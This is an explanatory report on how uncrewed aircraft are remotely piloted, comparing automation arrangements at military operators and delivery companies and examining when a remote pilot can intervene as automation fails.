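# How uncrewed aircraft are piloted remotely, and whether the pilot can intervene when automation fails

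## Remote pilots, automation and the ways to intervene

An uncrewed aircraft flies without a pilot on board. A remote pilot on the ground is responsible for it in flight, whether flying it by hand or watching software fly it. The aircraft vary widely. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, a survey by Hobbs, a human factors researcher at San José State University and NASA's Ames Research Center, covers many types. They include vehicles the size of insects, the 18 kg ScanEagle, which takes off from a catapult, and the 6,700 kg Global Hawk, a jet for long flights at high altitude. Operators use uncrewed aircraft to inspect pipelines, map land, watch wildfires and deliver goods.

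Most of these aircraft do much of their own flying, and the argument that a flight is safe often depends on the remote pilot stepping in when the automation fails. Whether the pilot can do that depends on what has failed and what the equipment allows the pilot to do from the ground.

### Aircraft, control station and link

An uncrewed aircraft system consists of the aircraft, a control station and a link. The remote pilot works from the control station, which is a set of screens, controls and software. The station for a large aircraft may fill a room, and Hobbs compares the more sophisticated stations to industrial control rooms. The link is the radio or satellite connection that carries commands to the aircraft and data back. A ground antenna can provide the link while the aircraft is within its line of sight, but beyond that a satellite has to relay the signal.

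On larger aircraft, the link usually also carries the pilot's conversation with air traffic control, which the aircraft's own radio relays. Losing the link therefore cuts off that conversation when controllers most want to hear from the pilot. In a focus group held by Hobbs and two co-workers, a remote pilot recalled losing the link and then spending several minutes looking for the controllers' telephone number.

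Remote pilots also do little steering because their commands arrive late over the link and sometimes do not arrive at all. An aircraft that needed constant corrections from the ground to stay upright would be hard to fly by satellite and could not survive an interruption. Almost every uncrewed aircraft therefore has some automation on board, and the pilot becomes, as Hobbs puts it, a supervisory controller. If the link is interrupted for long enough, the aircraft follows a pre-set plan without the pilot, a condition called lost link.

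### Three layers of automation

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, describe the control of an uncrewed aircraft as three nested loops. The innermost loop stabilises the aircraft and controls its motion. The next handles navigation, keeping the aircraft on its route and out of forbidden areas. The outermost manages the mission, which covers decisions about where to go, what to do there and when to give up. A person or a computer can run either of the two inner loops. The outermost requires judgement, experience and abstract reasoning, which Cummings and colleagues thought in 2007 automation in general could not supply. Three incidents that pilots reported to Hobbs's focus groups each correspond roughly to a different loop, and the remedy differs each time.

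In one case, the throttle stuck during a climb and the aircraft did not level off at its commanded altitude. The pilot could not hear the engine or feel the climb continue, and noticed only when the display showed the aircraft 300 feet too high. The fault was in the innermost loop, where the automation had lost control of the engine, so a new route would not have helped. A pilot in this situation has to control height and speed by some other means, if the control station offers any, or choose where to bring the aircraft down.

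Another pilot ordered a holding pattern, the racetrack-shaped circuit that an aircraft flies while it waits, and the aircraft turned the wrong way. The pilot overrode it and repeated the order, but it turned the wrong way again. The pilot's second attempt to redirect it succeeded. The aircraft was stable throughout, and correcting its course took a new navigation command, which requires no manual flying skill.

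The third crew set a lost-link plan before departure and did not update it during the flight. After a certain point, if the link had broken, the plan would have sent the aircraft into high ground on the way to its next waypoint. Nothing had malfunctioned, and the software would have followed its instructions exactly. The link happened to hold, and the next crew found the error when they took over. Rewriting the plan was enough to correct it, but a pilot could do that only while the link was up.

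Because the control loops are nested, a failure in an inner loop also affects the loops outside it. If the aircraft cannot hold itself level, its route and its mission fail too. The pilot must also attend to the inner loops first. Cummings and colleagues point out that flying by hand uses up most of a person's mental capacity and leaves little for navigation or the mission. They attribute numerous crashes of the Predator, a US military aircraft, to operators who attended to the loops in the wrong order. They also include a loop for monitoring the health of all systems, which they say becomes a distant, secondary task as soon as the operator is busy with something else. This weakens any safety argument that relies on the pilot to notice a failure.

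### What a supervisor does

The idea of supervisory control is older than most uncrewed aircraft. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) base the term on the way a supervisor works with staff. The supervisor gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff, and the person sets goals, watches the computer carry them out and adjusts now and then. Sheridan and Hennessy divide this work into a five-step cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening where necessary and learning from the result. Their simplest example of a supervisor is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors.

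They use "intervening" narrowly, to mean breaking into the automatic loop to stop a task, start another or handle an emergency by hand. They count small corrections to a setting as monitoring. This distinction is hard to apply to a remote pilot, since changing the altitude once may be all that a situation needs. It is more practical to call any pilot action that changes what the automation is doing an intervention, and to keep "takeover" for when the pilot assumes a task that the automation was performing.

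A later list in Sheridan's *Automation* includes diagnosing the problem as a separate step between monitoring and intervening. How much diagnosis a pilot needs depends on the failure. The pilot with the wayward holding pattern could repeat the command without knowing why it had failed, but a pilot can't deal sensibly with a stuck throttle while believing that the engine is responding to commands. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that the supervisor always sees and acts through the computer, so the evidence for any diagnosis comes through the system that may be at fault. They add that an operator's checking depends on how trustworthy the system seems, which may have little to do with how trustworthy it is.

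The degree of automation also varies by function. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separate four functions that a machine can take over to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. Hobbs describes three kinds of display for detect and avoid, the task of keeping clear of other aircraft without a pilot on board to see them. An informative display shows the traffic and leaves the pilot to work out the rest. A suggestive display adds a range of possible manoeuvres and may mark areas to avoid. A directive display gives the pilot one manoeuvre to carry out. Hobbs expected that aircraft with ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system then in development, would also have to act on its advice without the pilot, because the link might be down and the response has to be quick. The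 same aircraft may leave every decision about its mission to a person, so a single overall level of automation would not describe it usefully.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning question whether frameworks like this one, built on levels of automation, predict human performance in complex work well enough to guide design. That is a good reason not to predict a pilot's performance from the level of automation. The four functions are still useful for recording what the pilot does and what the automation does.

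People in aviation also talk of a pilot "in the loop" or "on the loop". A pilot in the loop makes the decisions at every stage of the flight. A pilot on the loop watches and can overrule the machine, which starts actions without prior approval. Marchbank's article *The unseen hand*, in the magazine Flight Safety Australia, takes this distinction from Mitchell Bannink, an airline first officer and chief remote pilot at the University of Adelaide. Hobbs, however, uses "in the loop" only for continuous manual control, so a document that uses the phrase should define it.

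Cummings and colleagues distinguish more exactly between management by consent, in which the automation proposes an action and waits for approval, and management by exception, in which it acts unless the operator vetoes the action in time. If the pilot does nothing, whether from distraction, confusion or a dead screen, the action is blocked under consent but goes ahead under exception. Management by consent also makes every decision wait for a person, and Cummings and colleagues cite experiments in which performance dropped sharply as the workload grew. Management by exception reduces that queue. Their warning example is the US Army's Patriot missile system, which gave its operators about 15 seconds to veto an engagement. During the Iraq war it shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The displays were confusing and often wrong, the operators lacked training,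 and nobody used the veto.

### Four kinds of intervention

A remote pilot can intervene in four ways, and each relies on different parts of the system still working.

| Kind of intervention | What the pilot does | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Contingency command | Gives a high-level order such as hold, return, divert or land now, which the automation carries out | The link long enough to send the order; stabilisation; navigation; a stored procedure that suits the place |
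| Change of mode or route | Selects another automatic mode, or edits the waypoints, altitude or speed | The link; stabilisation; path following; the pilot's knowledge of what lies around the aircraft |
| Hand flying | Steers with continuous control inputs | A quick and steady link; engine and control surfaces; flight controls at the station; a practised pilot |
| Flight termination | Ends the flight at once, for instance by stopping the motors or releasing a parachute | A way for the signal to reach the aircraft; the termination device; a tolerable place to come down |

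The statement "the pilot can intervene", which appears in many safety documents, is largely uninformative unless it specifies the kind of intervention. A command to return home cannot free a stuck throttle, and manual flying skill cannot help when a lost-link plan leads the aircraft into a hillside. A station with no flight controls may still let the pilot send a very effective contingency command, while a joystick may be nearly useless over a satellite link.

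Contingency commands are useful mostly because of work done before take-off. Before NASA flew its Ikhana aircraft over wildfires in the western United States in 2007, planners identified more than 280 emergency landing sites that it could glide to after a complete engine failure. The pilot would then have had only to pick a site and, as Hobbs notes, perhaps check that it was clear of people, before the descending aircraft lost contact.

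Flight termination has no real counterpart in crewed flying. With nobody on board, the people at risk are those on the ground and in other aircraft, so the pilot's best decision may be to crash the aircraft deliberately. Hobbs suspects that the habit of trying to save the aircraft, learned in crewed flying, may serve remote pilots badly. But the ability to terminate a flight is also a hazard. The first Global Hawk to be lost crashed because someone sent a termination message by mistake.

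Sometimes the right way for a pilot to intervene is to cut the link and let the aircraft follow its contingency program. Marchbank recounts the crash of another Global Hawk near Grand Forks Air Force Base, North Dakota, in August 2021. Fourteen hours into the flight, the ground workstation locked up. The aircraft was programmed to return to base automatically after such a failure, but the pilot did not cut the link, and the aircraft arrived too high, attempted a missed approach and flew into the ground north of the base. Air Force investigators concluded that it would have descended on a normal approach if the pilot had cut the link.

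### What the remote pilot cannot sense

Hobbs notes that a pilot on board can, without trying, hear hail on the fuselage, smell a fire, feel turbulence and see ice on the windshield. A remote pilot has displays, many of them text and numbers, and perhaps a camera with a narrow field of view. Hobbs mentions one pilot who apparently did not know that the aircraft was upside down shortly before it crashed. The connection to the aircraft can also fail in ways that cannot happen in a cockpit, for instance when someone unplugs a cable or a screen lock shuts the pilot out.

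UNSW's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2019), a summary of research at the University of New South Wales, links the loss of sights and sounds to accident rates higher than those of crewed aircraft. It adds that pilots usually have no live sound when flying beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). In 2015 the US Air Force lost its MQ-9s, a large uncrewed type, at a rate of 4.0 per 100,000 flying hours, against 0.41 for its crewed aircraft. But Hobbs attributes part of the difference to uncertified components and a lack of backup systems, and part to control stations designed with little attention to human factors, so these figures don't show how much the loss of sights and sounds contributes.

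Designers can restore some of the missing information through sound, vibration or better graphics. Hobbs thinks that a remote pilot with a well-designed traffic display will almost certainly know more about nearby aircraft than a pilot who has only a window. But designers usually make up for a missing sense with more automation. Bannink gives the example of a dive, which a pilot on board can recognize from the rush of wind. A remote pilot lacks that cue, so software has to detect the dive, and the pilot depends more on the software.

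### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem with this arrangement in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before civil drones. She wrote mainly about chemical and power plants, with examples from the flight deck. She starts from the observation that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then watch the automation and take over in the rare, difficult cases it cannot handle.

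Automation also erodes the skills and knowledge a person needs to take over. Manual skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner when something goes wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. Knowledge of how the process behaves fades too, because it comes from controlling the process and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the first generation of operators to monitor automated systems were relying on skills from their manual days that their successors would never acquire. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. In manual plants, they would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who steps in only when an alarm sounds has no time for this and has to act on minimal information.

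Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happened. Alarms can alert a pilot whose attention has lapsed, but someone still has to notice when an alarm has failed. Good automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. For example, an autopilot might hold altitude by adding power while ice builds up on the wings. The remote pilot, unable to see the ice, would have only the power reading to go by.

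The person can be a strength as well as a weakness. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies Bainbridge's theme to her own profession and argues that many engineering solutions work only because of the human variability that engineers try to suppress. The incidents in Hobbs's survey lend this some support, since pilots redirected the wayward aircraft and caught the outdated plan. Pilots chose which incidents to describe, however, so the survey shows that people do rescue flights but not how often.

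Bainbridge's remedies depend on how quickly a failure develops. If the operator has several minutes to work out what is happening, manual action can be enough. For somewhat faster failures, responses practised on a realistic simulator may give the operator more time. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she recommends doing it automatically. This is possible for a small drone over an empty field but not for an airliner. She sees no useful role for the operator in failures that run their course within seconds. These need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and if nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advises against building the plant.

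## Describing who controls what in each arrangement

Companies and regulators use words such as "autonomous", "supervised" and "remotely piloted" loosely, and two systems with the same label can leave their pilots with very different powers. A designer or assessor learns more by putting five questions to the manual and to the people who run the system:

1. What can the pilot command?
2. Over what link do the commands travel?
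3. How many aircraft does the pilot have in the air at once?
4. What does the automation do without the pilot's consent?
5. What happens if the pilot does nothing?

Who controls what can change during a flight, so it helps to describe take-off, cruise, landing and flight after the link is lost separately.

### The questions applied to one delivery drone

In 2023 UPS Flight Forward, the parcel company's drone subsidiary, asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let it move its pilots to an operations centre in Kentucky, from which they would fly deliveries in North Carolina, Florida and Ohio. The FAA granted the request in *Exemption No. 18339D* (2023), which sets out the arrangement as the company described it. The aircraft is the Matternet M2, a small quadcopter.

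Of the four kinds of intervention, the pilot has only contingency commands: Hold, Reverse Course, Resume and Emergency Land. Planners load the route beforehand, and the crew cannot change it. A pilot who learns of a helicopter approaching from the left therefore can't steer to the right, and has to stop, turn back or land.

The operations centre connects to the outside world over a fibre line, with cable and mobile connections in reserve. If the mission control software fails, the pilot transfers the aircraft to a backup control station and tries to reconnect or land it from there. UPS planned to start with one aircraft per pilot. A supervisor in the same centre would oversee several pilots and help them as needed.

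The aircraft can take some actions without the remote pilot's consent. If its onboard fault monitoring system detects that it can no longer fly safely, the system releases a parachute, which has its own battery in case the main power fails. The parachute also opens if the aircraft crosses its geofence, the virtual boundary around the route. If a failure of the main flight management computer cuts the link for longer than a set time, the aircraft flies to the nearest of several landing zones that planners chose in advance.

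If the pilot does nothing, the outcome depends on the emergency. After a disabling fault in the air, the parachute opens automatically. When another aeroplane approaches, a ground radar tracks it, and the pilot's display turns yellow with a spoken "caution", then red with a spoken "warning" if the aeroplane is on course to come too close. UPS defined a safe distance as 250 feet vertically or 2,000 feet horizontally. At the red alert the pilot has to order a manoeuvre, and if the pilot misses the alert, the drone will presumably stay on its route. A phrase like "highly automated with pilot oversight" would hide how much more the pilot matters in the second emergency than in the first.

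### Automation that asks and automation that acts

The answer about consent should state whether the automation waits for approval (management by consent) or goes ahead unless the pilot vetoes the action (management by exception). For example, a delivery drone's software might calculate that the battery will not last the trip home and pick a nearby landing site. It can propose the diversion and wait for approval, start a countdown that the pilot can stop, or divert at once and inform the pilot afterwards. In the last case, the pilot can neither approve nor veto the diversion.

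Whether consent or veto is safer depends on which mistake would do more harm. Suppose the battery is running out and the pilot is busy elsewhere. A drone that needs the pilot's consent to land will be lost, but one that lands unless the pilot vetoes it will be saved. If the battery sensor is faulty and there are people on the proposed landing site, veto is more dangerous, because the drone will land there unless the pilot notices and stops it. Designers therefore have to choose between consent and veto for each action. The software can reasonably land early at a prepared, empty site without waiting for the pilot, because an unnecessary landing there does little damage. Descending into a street because of a reading from one sensor is harder to justify.

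A pilot can veto an automated action only if they are told about it before it starts, have time to judge it and have a command that stops it. Manuals that describe an "override" often leave out one of these conditions. An alert that appears as the parachute opens is useful for sending out a recovery team, but it comes too late for the pilot to stop the parachute from opening.

Approvals and vetoes also travel over the link. When the link breaks, an action that needs approval can't happen, and an action that the pilot could have vetoed becomes fully automatic. An arrangement built on consent therefore also needs a set of actions that the aircraft can take without it. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) for the Hummingbird, a delivery drone made by Alphabet's subsidiary Wing, require the aircraft to carry out a predetermined action automatically when it loses the link, and the flight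 manual must describe that action. The manual must also specify the minimum link strength at which active control is assured, and either the design or an operating limit must prevent take-off below that level.

Under management by consent, the queue of decisions awaiting a person's approval grows with the fleet. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) presents a control system from the company MSBAI that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft. A rules engine checks each consequential action against fixed limits, and a person approves such actions and can override the software. Whether one person could keep up would depend largely on how many actions count as consequential. If every route change counted, the person would be tempted to approve them without looking.

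### Hand flying within sight and through a camera

The pilot has the most direct control when flying a small drone within sight using a handheld controller. The radio link is short, and commands take effect almost at once. But even here the pilot rarely controls the motors directly. On a typical camera drone, the sticks set speed and direction, and software works out how fast each motor should turn. If the pilot lets go, the drone stops and hovers. Many models also fly back to their take-off point when the battery runs low or the link drops. Racing drones have much less automation, and letting go of the controls can cause a crash within seconds.

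This pilot usually has all four kinds of intervention, because the controller also offers automatic modes, a return command and some way to stop the motors. US rules for small drones limit a pilot to flying one aircraft at a time, within sight, unless the FAA grants a waiver.

The pilot of the US Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper, like that of its smaller, now retired predecessor, the MQ-1 Predator, sits indoors at a control station. The pilot can fly by hand with a stick and throttle, looking ahead through a camera in the aircraft's nose, while a second crew member operates the sensors. An autopilot can hold height, speed and heading or follow a route, so the pilot does not steer continuously through a flight that may last most of a day.

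For years, two crews shared each of these flights. A crew near the runway handled takeoff and landing over a direct radio link. Once the aircraft was established in the air, they handed control to a mission crew, often on another continent, who flew it by satellite. The work was split because a satellite link delays both the pilot's commands and the picture the pilot sees. A pilot who tries to correct a bounce while landing by satellite is reacting to one that is already over. The same delay is tolerable in cruise, when the autopilot holds the aircraft steady.

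The mission crew has the same stick as the landing crew, but how useful it is depends on the link, and precise hand flying was practical only near the airfield. An assessor who asked what the pilot can command, but not about the link, would record that the pilot could fly by hand for the whole flight.

Later versions of the MQ-9 have an automatic take-off and landing system, so the pilot can supervise the landing instead of flying it. This removes much of the need to station pilots skilled in manual flying beside every runway. Pilots of these aircraft can still change modes and routes, rewrite the lost-link plan and fly by hand as far as the link allows. As a last resort, they can deliberately crash the aircraft on empty ground.

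If the link is working and the pilot does nothing, the aircraft stays in its last mode. An aircraft following a route goes to the next waypoint, but one holding a heading flies straight on, wherever that leads. The lost-link plan doesn't activate, because the link is still working. Designers who rely on that plan as a general safety net need to check what triggers it.

### Flying by mode and waypoint

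The Global Hawk's control station has a mouse and keyboard instead of a stick. The pilot uses them to choose commands and change the planned route, and the aircraft takes off, flies the plan and lands by itself. The US Army's Gray Eagle, a relative of the Predator, also has an automatic take-off and landing system, and its operators direct it through a computer interface.

These pilots can still send contingency commands and change the aircraft's mode or route. The Global Hawk also has a termination command, which someone once sent by mistake. The pilots cannot fly the aircraft by hand, so they cannot directly correct its attitude or save a bad touchdown. Each crew still normally controls only one aircraft, because the pilot also has to manage the mission and talk to air traffic controllers.

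If a Global Hawk pilot does nothing, the aircraft carries on with its stored plan, including the landing. This is usually a good outcome, but the pilot has to know the plan. Kurt Carraway, a former Global Hawk instructor, said at a workshop covered in the National Academies' *Considerations for a Remote Pilot in Command* (2018) that his unit spent much more time teaching the aircraft's logic than teaching good landings, because the aircraft landed itself. Pilots of crewed aircraft learn to think ahead of the aircraft, and Carraway found that this is very hard for someone who doesn't understand what the automation will do when it enters a failure state.

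The accident near Grand Forks fits his point because the pilot had to know what the aircraft would do without the link to see that cutting it would help.

### Supervising a delivery fleet

At delivery companies, pilots no longer direct each flight. Blanks, in *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery*, described Wing's centres in Palo Alto and the Dallas area in 2022. Pilots there have no joystick or camera feed. The software plans each route, checks the health of the aircraft and responds to contingencies, while the pilots watch the fleet, the weather and other air traffic and answer alerts. Ground staff do anything that requires touching an aircraft, such as repositioning it on its charging pad.

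*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which Oregon State University researchers, working with Wing, recorded six of the company's pilots supervising simulated deliveries from two monitors. One monitor showed Wing's own interface and the weather. The other showed a mock chat channel and crewed aircraft that broadcast their position by ADS-B, a standard radio system. Most of what the researchers logged was pilots viewing information by clicking on an aircraft for details, pointing at it, or zooming and moving the map. The pilots' main intervention was to pause operations, which stopped further aircraft from setting out. The researchers expected them to do this when they saw that the weather had turned bad.

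Pausing a fleet works differently from steering one aircraft. It prevents new exposure to a hazard but does not by itself rescue a drone that is already in trouble. If the pilot did nothing in the simulation, aircraft kept setting out and flying into the new weather. The researchers had replaced Wing's live weather tools with a text display they could control, so the real system may give the pilot more help.

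An earlier FAA *Certificate of Waiver* for Wing required a "land now" function for each aircraft and routes planned so that a fault in one aircraft would not spread to others. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025), which replaced it, requires each aircraft to have an independent flight termination system and the control station to have automated emergency actions, such as returning to base, descending or holding position. If an aircraft loses its link, it must first follow a predetermined route to regain it, then fall back on the lost-link procedure in Wing's application.

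The same waiver allows manual flight "as necessary", but a pilot in the centre that Blanks described has no control stick or picture to fly by. Flying by hand would need other equipment and probably a person on site. An assessor should therefore record which commands are available at the responsible pilot's station, whatever the permit allows.

The number of aircraft per Wing pilot has climbed quickly. In Christiansburg, Virginia, the company was operating with two aircraft per pilot when the FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* considered raising the number to eight at times of high demand. By January 2024 the FAA's criteria for the Hummingbird envisaged up to 20. *Wing Drone Delivery* (Raju, 2026), a set of company slides from May, gives 32 aircraft per pilot under Part 135, the US rules for air carriers, with a limit of six launch sites ("nests"). It gives 50 in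 Australia and 100 under Part 107, the US rules for small drones, with no limit on nests in either case.

The 2025 waiver's limit of 100 aircraft per pilot does not apply to ordinary paid deliveries, because the waiver bars flights beyond the pilot's sight from carrying other people's goods for payment. The ratio also leaves out the visual observers who share the work. The waiver requires enough of them to watch the airspace for at least two miles around each aircraft, whereas Wing's main US operations use none, according to Raju's slides. All these ratios are upper limits, so a pilot with permission for 32 aircraft may have only five in the air on a quiet morning.

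Zipline, which delivers medical supplies and shopping in several countries, has a similar arrangement with a more visible automatic response. Zipline (2026), a set of slides from May, lists an approval for 100 aircraft per pilot. A separate FAA *Certificate of Waiver* allows the company to fly beyond the pilot's sight with more than one aircraft per pilot. In written answers published in *Zipline* (2026), a profile by the drone news site DroneXL, the company says its newer aircraft runs over 500 safety checks per second. If a check finds a problem, the aircraft may return to a dock. If the software determines that the aircraft must land immediately, it releases a parachute, stops the propellers and sounds an alert, and a local team collects the aircraft.

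Zipline's account of that sequence includes no step where a pilot approves the parachute. Its staff monitor every flight, but DroneXL reports that no flight has a joystick pilot or a live video feed. The parachute can therefore deploy without waiting for a person to notice the problem and decide what to do. The aircraft can also come down wherever it happens to be. One came down on a Texas highway in September 2026 without injuring anyone.

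Zipline nevertheless gives its pilots a great deal of responsibility. *Fleet Commander (Remote Pilot in Command)* (2026), its job advertisement from July, describes a person who makes the "final safety call" for several aircraft at once, decides on launches, diversions and recoveries, and deals with lost communications and degraded automation. This is compatible with an aircraft that chooses its own emergency response only if the pilot and the software make different decisions. The pilot can make decisions that take minutes, such as stopping launches before a storm or diverting aircraft around a closed area, while the software handles sudden failures in the air. A good description of the arrangement would specify this division and who acts in borderline cases, such as a slow loss of battery capacity.

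Amazon's MK30 drone chooses its own landing place in an unplanned landing. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the drone begins a "safe contingent landing" when it meets unexpected weather, obstacles or traffic, or when several systems fail. It changes from forward to vertical flight and scans the ground for a clear spot. One landed this way after clipping an internet cable in Waco, Texas, in November 2025. Amazon says that in flight beyond visual line of sight, a remote pilot monitors and controls the drone by instruments "at all times", but this definition doesn't specify which commands the pilot can give. The FAA (2022) envisaged up to 20 aircraft per pilot for the MK27-2, but that was a plan for an earlier model, so it is weak evidence of how many MK30s one person supervises now.

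### Passengers, light shows and shared fleets

Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, is developing a passenger aircraft with no pilot on board. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* reports on a simulation with NASA in which one supervisor oversaw three aircraft on fixed routes between two airfields near San Francisco. The aircraft flew under instrument flight rules among conventional traffic, and the supervisor talked directly to air traffic controllers, who followed their existing procedures. The researchers measured response times, delays, workload and situational awareness in routine flight and in planned contingencies.

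Talking to air traffic controllers affects how many aircraft one person can handle. A delivery pilot may go a whole shift without speaking to a controller, but the Wisk supervisor has to listen, reply and carry out instructions for three aircraft whose calls may overlap. The supervisor must at least be able to change an aircraft's route, height or speed, because a controller may ask for any of these. The one-to-three ratio comes from a simulation and, unlike the delivery companies' approved ratios, does not describe current practice.

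The Chinese regulator certified the design of EHang's two-seat EH216-S aircraft in October 2023. It flies pre-set routes, and its passengers have no flight controls. Staff in a command centre on the ground monitor the flight and can intervene.

Flight termination is much harder to justify when the aircraft carries passengers, unless it has a parachute that can bring them down alive. Without one, safety depends more on contingency commands and route changes, and the automatic landing has to work even in places where a delivery company would accept a broken drone.

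Drone light shows have by far the highest ratios, with hundreds or thousands of aircraft per operator. Adams and colleagues call them a compelling example of how automation can offset the growing number of aircraft. In a typical show, each drone stores its own path before take-off and follows it against a shared clock, so the operator commands the whole formation to start, hold, return or land. If a drone strays, software usually brings it down or cuts its motors. If the operator does nothing, the show runs to its end and the drones land. The show also takes place over one site that the organisers can keep clear of people. These conditions limit the comparison with a delivery fleet spread across a city, where each aircraft has its own route, weather and surroundings, and one command may not suit them all.

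In an m:N operation, a team of pilots shares a fleet, and aircraft can pass from one pilot to another as the workload shifts. UPS's centre in Kentucky has several pilots and a supervisor, but it is not quite an m:N operation because each aircraft has its own assigned pilot. In a true m:N team, someone has to be able to tell at every moment who has authority over a given aircraft. Otherwise "the pilot does nothing" can happen even with two attentive pilots, because each believes the other is dealing with the alert. In slides from May 2026, Zipline recommends that regulators develop m:N approvals that can grow with the fleet.

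When a team of pilots shares control of an aircraft, the control station they use determines how they can intervene. Sharing control adds a handover between pilots, which may delay an intervention that a single pilot could make at once.

### Why developers give up hand flying

Landing was the first reason to automate control. It demands the most precise control close to the ground, and a remote pilot attempts it without feeling the aircraft move. Military operators damaged many early uncrewed aircraft while landing them remotely. An automatic system on board measures height and speed directly and reacts without the delay of the link to the pilot.

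Hand flying takes long practice to learn, and the skill fades without it, as Bainbridge warned. Carraway thought that the US Air Force had "turned a corner" when it began to train pilots of uncrewed aircraft without first sending them through conventional pilot training. Zipline's initial course for fleet commanders lasts about two weeks. Applicants need an FAA remote pilot certificate and experience in a safety-critical operation. The job advertisement also lists quick decision-making and the ability to read telemetry, but not manual flying skill. A short course is cheaper, but it leaves fleet commanders unable to take over by hand even if the equipment allowed it.

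For delivery companies, the decisive reason to automate is scale. Flying 96 drones by hand would take 96 pilots, but only three would be needed at Wing's ratio of 32 drones per pilot. Blanks states this aim openly, saying that automation lets one operator manage ever larger areas.

Some pilots want more control than this leaves them. When the FAA consulted on the Hummingbird's criteria, the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, asked that the pilot be able to re-route the aircraft and that the control station let the pilot intervene. The FAA answered that the requests were too specific for general criteria and that its existing language covered the underlying issues. That language includes a test in which the pilot overrides any preprogramming to resolve a potentially unsafe condition, in any phase of flight. The union's request falls between two designs that might each pass this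 test, a "land now" button and a full set of steering controls.

Pilots also distrust automation that allows only one way of doing a task. At the National Academies' workshop, David Arterburn, who had managed the first computer-mediated flight controls for the US Army's Black Hawk helicopter, recalled that the system worked very well from an engineer's point of view. When Army pilots flew missions with it in a simulator, it hindered them, because they flew the same task in more ways than the designers had allowed for. The case suggests that designers should watch pilots handle real tasks before deciding which commands to remove, but it does not show that remote pilots need a stick, because the Black Hawk has its crew on board.

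Hand flying is valuable where the pilot can see the aircraft and has a link with little delay, for example during a close inspection of a bridge or when a drone loses satellite navigation within the pilot's sight. For a fleet beyond the horizon with no camera feed, a joystick would be of little use. It is more realistic to require that the pilot be able to change an aircraft's route, which would let the pilot respond to a hazard that the stored procedures did not anticipate.

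### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Link | Aircraft per pilot | What the automation does without consent | If the pilot does nothing | Interventions that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand flying within sight | Direct radio | 1 | Stabilises; often returns on low battery or lost link | Typical camera drone hovers | All four |
| MQ-1 and MQ-9 | Direct radio near the runway, satellite beyond | 1 | Holds the selected mode; follows the lost-link plan | Continues in its last mode | All four, but hand flying suffers from satellite delay and termination means a deliberate crash |
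| Global Hawk and Gray Eagle | Direct radio or satellite | Normally 1 | Flies the plan; lands | Continues with the stored plan | Contingency command; mode or route; termination on the Global Hawk |
| UPS with the Matternet M2 | Remote network with backups | 1 at the start (2023) | Releases the parachute; lands after lost link | Parachute still opens after a disabling fault; traffic conflict remains | Contingency command |
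| Wing | Remote data link | 32 for US air-carrier deliveries, 50 in Australia, 100 under a restricted US waiver (2025–26) | Plans routes; responds to contingencies | Flights and launches continue | Contingency command, including a pause of the fleet; termination under the waiver |
| Zipline | Remote data link | Up to 100 (2026) | Returns to a dock or releases the parachute | Flights continue; onboard checks still trigger a response | Contingency command, including diversion |
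| Amazon Prime Air | Remote data link | Up to 20 planned for an older model (2022) | Chooses a landing spot and lands | Flight continues or the aircraft lands itself | Pilot's commands not specified in the company's description |
| Wisk and EHang | Remote data link | 3 in simulation (Wisk) | Flies the set route | Flight continues on its route | Contingency command; route changes for Wisk; termination barely usable with passengers |
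| Drone light show | Local radio | Hundreds or thousands | Follows stored paths; removes strays | Show finishes and the drones land | Contingency command to the whole formation; usually termination |
| m:N team | As for the control station in use | N aircraft shared by m pilots | Depends on the aircraft | Depends on the aircraft; pilots may each wait for the other | Those of the control station, sometimes after a handover |

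## Working out whether the pilot has time to act

A pilot who has all four kinds of intervention still needs time to use one. The time available runs from the start of a failure to the last moment an intervention can still prevent harm. The time needed runs from the start of the failure until the intervention takes effect on the aircraft. An intervention works only if the time needed is shorter than the time available.

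Both intervals begin when something goes wrong, which may be long before an alert appears. A test that measures from the alert leaves out the time the software took to raise it.

### Eight parts of the time needed

| Part | What happens | What can lengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The system recognises the failure and raises an alert | Slow sensors; a rule that an odd reading must persist |
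| Downlink delay | The alert travels to the control station | Satellite relay; a congested network |
| Noticing | The pilot becomes aware of the alert | Work on another aircraft; a long quiet spell |
| Understanding | The pilot works out what is wrong | Several alerts at once; readings from the faulty system |
| Deciding | The pilot chooses an intervention | Options that each put someone at risk |
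| Entering the command | The pilot selects the aircraft and gives the order | Menus and confirmation screens |
| Uplink delay | The command travels to the aircraft | The same causes as on the way down |
| Aircraft response | The aircraft changes what it is doing | Momentum; a slow climb or descent |

Software that raises an alert at a single odd reading detects failures sooner but produces many false alarms, so designers often make it wait until the reading has persisted for a moment. In a silent failure, the software raises no alert, and there is no upper limit on how long the pilot may take to notice.

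The downlink delay also differs between video and numerical readings. *A Telecom Perspective on the Internet of Drones* (2018) lists encoding, decoding and display as steps for video but not for control data. The camera view on a pilot's screen can therefore be older than the height reading next to it.

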